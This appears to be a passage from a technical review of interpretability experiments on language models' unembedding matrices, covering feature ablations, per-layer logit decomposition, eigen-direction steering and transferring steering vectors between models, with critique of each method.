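An ablation in *Learning to Read Out* looks more like a test of what the model uses. He et al. took Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 1,000 of training and scored them with a version of the final unembedding matrix rebuilt from their dictionary of 24,576 features. The prompts required a choice between singular and plural verbs, as in "The keys to the cabinet". They used half of the 320 prompts to find the eight features that contributed most to the correct verb's lead over the wrong one. They then edited the rebuilt matrix and tested it on the other half.

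| Features in the rebuilt matrix | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 0.900 |
| All except the eight | 0.487 |
| Only the eight | 0.938 |
| All except matched random features | 0.931 |

The random features matched the eight in the length of their directions, how often they were active and the sign of their contributions. The differences between 0.900, 0.931 and 0.938 don't mean much, because they amount to at most six of the 160 test prompts, but the fall to chance is a large effect. It is also surprising that so few features suffice, because a row in these dictionaries uses a few hundred on average.

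But the edit changes the rows that score a state after the model has computed it, so no layer received a different input. He and colleagues say this, and describe the result as causal evidence about the rebuilt matrix's scores on these states. The pairing is also artificial, since Pythia-1B never combined its step-1,000 states with its final matrix during training. The earlier rotation check showed how much the accuracy of this pairing depends on the exact coordinates.

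Results on other tasks show that such an ablation is easy to overinterpret. One task asks the model to complete "84 is greater than" with the smaller of two numbers. The rebuilt matrix scored 0.512, which is chance, yet removing eight features lowered its accuracy to 0.084. He et al. suggest that these features pushed towards the right answer and others cancelled them, so removing the eight left the others unopposed. A large drop can therefore show that features contributed to the output without showing that they made the model succeed. On another task, deciding which of two people received an object, no small set of features accounted for the choice on these early states.

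### What the layers write along row features

The score can also be divided by layer, which at least shows which layers contribute to a row feature. *Sparse Readout Prism* does this for the prompt "The source has not been checked yet. The appropriate next action is to", after which Qwen3.5-2B's logit for "verify" was 4.31 higher than its logit for "assume". The paper holds the final normalisation's scale fixed, so that each layer's output makes a separate contribution to this difference, and then splits each contribution by feature.

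The last layer contributed only 0.7 logits overall because larger effects mostly offset each other. Features for verifying and checking contributed 3.5 logits, but other features, including some for "assume" and related verbs, cancelled most of this. This result comes from a single prompt and concerns only writing. Some layer must write along these directions for the logits to change, but that doesn't show that any other layer reads them.

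### Pushing on loud and quiet directions in the middle layers

Acharya and colleagues intervened earlier in the network. They split each of their 27 concept vectors into a loud part, along the top tenth of the eigenvectors of Σ, and a quiet part, along the bottom tenth. They then added one part or the other at four layers at once, 50%, 62%, 75% and 87% of the way through the network. They measured the damage by the model's perplexity on ten Wikipedia passages. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so it rises when the model predicts text less well.

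For each model, the table shows the strength that produced the clearest difference. The last column is calculated from their figures for the share of the rows' variance in each tenth.

| Model | Rise from loud part | Rise from quiet part | Variance in top tenth ÷ bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.8% | 1.8% | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 383% | 223% | 15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.6% | 2.9% | 15 |
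| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.4% | 1.5% | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.6% | 5.1% | 21 |

The loud part did significantly more damage in every model except Mistral. However, the researchers tried six strengths per model and decided afterwards to count only settings in which both parts raised perplexity by less than 1,000%. That left 13 of 30 settings. The difference was significant in seven of them, and each time the loud part did more damage, but the p-values aren't corrected for the number of tests.

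The cut-off makes sense for settings in which both parts wrecked the model, but it also excludes informative settings in which only one did. In Qwen2.5-3B at a strength of 20, the quiet part raised perplexity by 197,000% and the loud part by 82%. In Gemma-2-2B at 100, the loud part raised it by 401,000% and the quiet part by 153%. The cut-off therefore removed strong cases of both kinds, but the statement that no significant reversal occurred depends on it.

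A bigger problem is that adding loud directions should do more damage through their direct effect on the logits, even if the later layers don't use them, because loud directions are by definition the ones that change the logits most. For small changes, the extra loss grows roughly with the variance of the changes in the logits. If the two parts were equally long and acted only through this direct effect, the loud part should raise perplexity about 10 to 25 times as much as the quiet part. In the four models with small increases in perplexity, the measured ratios are between 1.1 and 2.7.

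This suggests that much of the damage comes from the later layers' response, and that this response depends much less on the eigenvectors of Σ than the logits do. The inference is rough because the calculation counts all tokens equally instead of weighting them by their probability, and because the paper doesn't specify whether the two parts had equal lengths. Concept vectors lean towards low variance in most models, so the quiet part could be the longer one if it wasn't rescaled, which would narrow the gap.

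The experiment also doesn't test directions derived from row contrasts, because the concept vectors came from hidden states and the matrix supplied only the axes for splitting them. Acharya and colleagues suggest that the quiet part might steer a model with less harm to its fluency, but they didn't establish whether it changes the concept as effectively as the whole vector does. Adding random vectors confined to each tenth would show whether the results depend on the concepts at all.

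### Carrying a steering vector to another model

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, use the matrix differently, to translate between two models' coordinates. They compared models within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. For each model, they computed the cosines between all pairs of 20,000 tokens, then correlated these cosines across models. Most correlations within a family were high, though Gemma 2 was an exception. They also compared neighbourhoods by rebuilding each token's vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, and found that most tokens had similar weights in different models.

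In the Llama 3 family, the unembedding matrices of the untied 8B and 70B models correlated strongly with those of the other models, but their input embeddings did not. Some similarity is expected, because models in a family share a tokenizer and probably much of their training text, and the rows of the unembedding matrix reflect statistics of that text.

Lee and colleagues transferred steering vectors between models by fitting a linear map from one model's unembedding rows to the other's, using 100,000 tokens that the models share. They applied this map to a steering vector from the first model and added the result to the second model's residual stream at a layer before the unembedding. They report that vectors from the 1B and 3B models could steer Llama 3 8B on behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal, and that transferred vectors also worked within the GPT-2 family.

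The map has a theoretical difficulty. A steering vector is a hidden-state direction, and if the rows change by A, hidden-state directions change by A⁻ᵀ. In the earlier four-word example, the vector (1, −1) changed the sex of the word but not its language. With A = diag(2, 0.5), the correct translation is (0.5, −2), which has exactly the same effect. Applying A itself gives (2, −0.5), which raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 0.5 and those of "roi" over "king" by 3.75.

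The two translations agree, up to scale, if A is a rotation multiplied by a constant. Such a map preserves angles, so the high correlations between cosines suggest that A is roughly of this form within a family, which may be why the method works. For models whose cosines match less well, the counterpart of A⁻ᵀ for spaces of different sizes might work better.

The Llama test also controls for the direct effect better than most steering experiments. Each question had two possible answers, labelled (a) and (b), in shuffled order. If later layers didn't use the vector, it would favour the same letter every time, whichever answer showed the behaviour, and this would largely average out. A consistent shift towards sycophantic answers, for example, probably requires later layers to combine the vector with the content of the question. The GPT-2 test lacks this control because it measured toxicity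 in generated text, where subtracting a vector could directly lower the scores of toxic words.

The transfer suggests that the coordinates of the unembedding matrix remain meaningful in earlier layers, at least enough to carry a vector from one model to another. The sycophancy direction came from the first model's activations, so the transfer doesn't show that the matrix contains it. Comparing the transfer with one that uses a map fitted to hidden states from the same layer would show how much is lost by relying on the matrix's rows.

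### Comparing the two kinds of direction

These experiments don't make the most direct comparison, between a direction built from rows and one learned from hidden states, tested at the same middle layer and on the same task. For male⇒female, the comparison could include the average row contrast r, its partner Σ⁻¹r, and the mean difference between hidden states after male and female words. The task should depend on the concept some distance after the intervention, such as choosing a pronoun ten words later.

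Adding the vector a at the middle layer and subtracting it just before the final normalisation removes its direct effect and leaves only Δ, the later layers' response. Random vectors of the same length would provide a baseline. If Σ⁻¹r changed the pronoun about as well as the mean difference did, we would have found a direction that the later layers use from the matrix alone. If it worked only in the last few layers, that would probably be because the coordinates change between layers, which also makes the logit lens unreliable in the middle of some networks.
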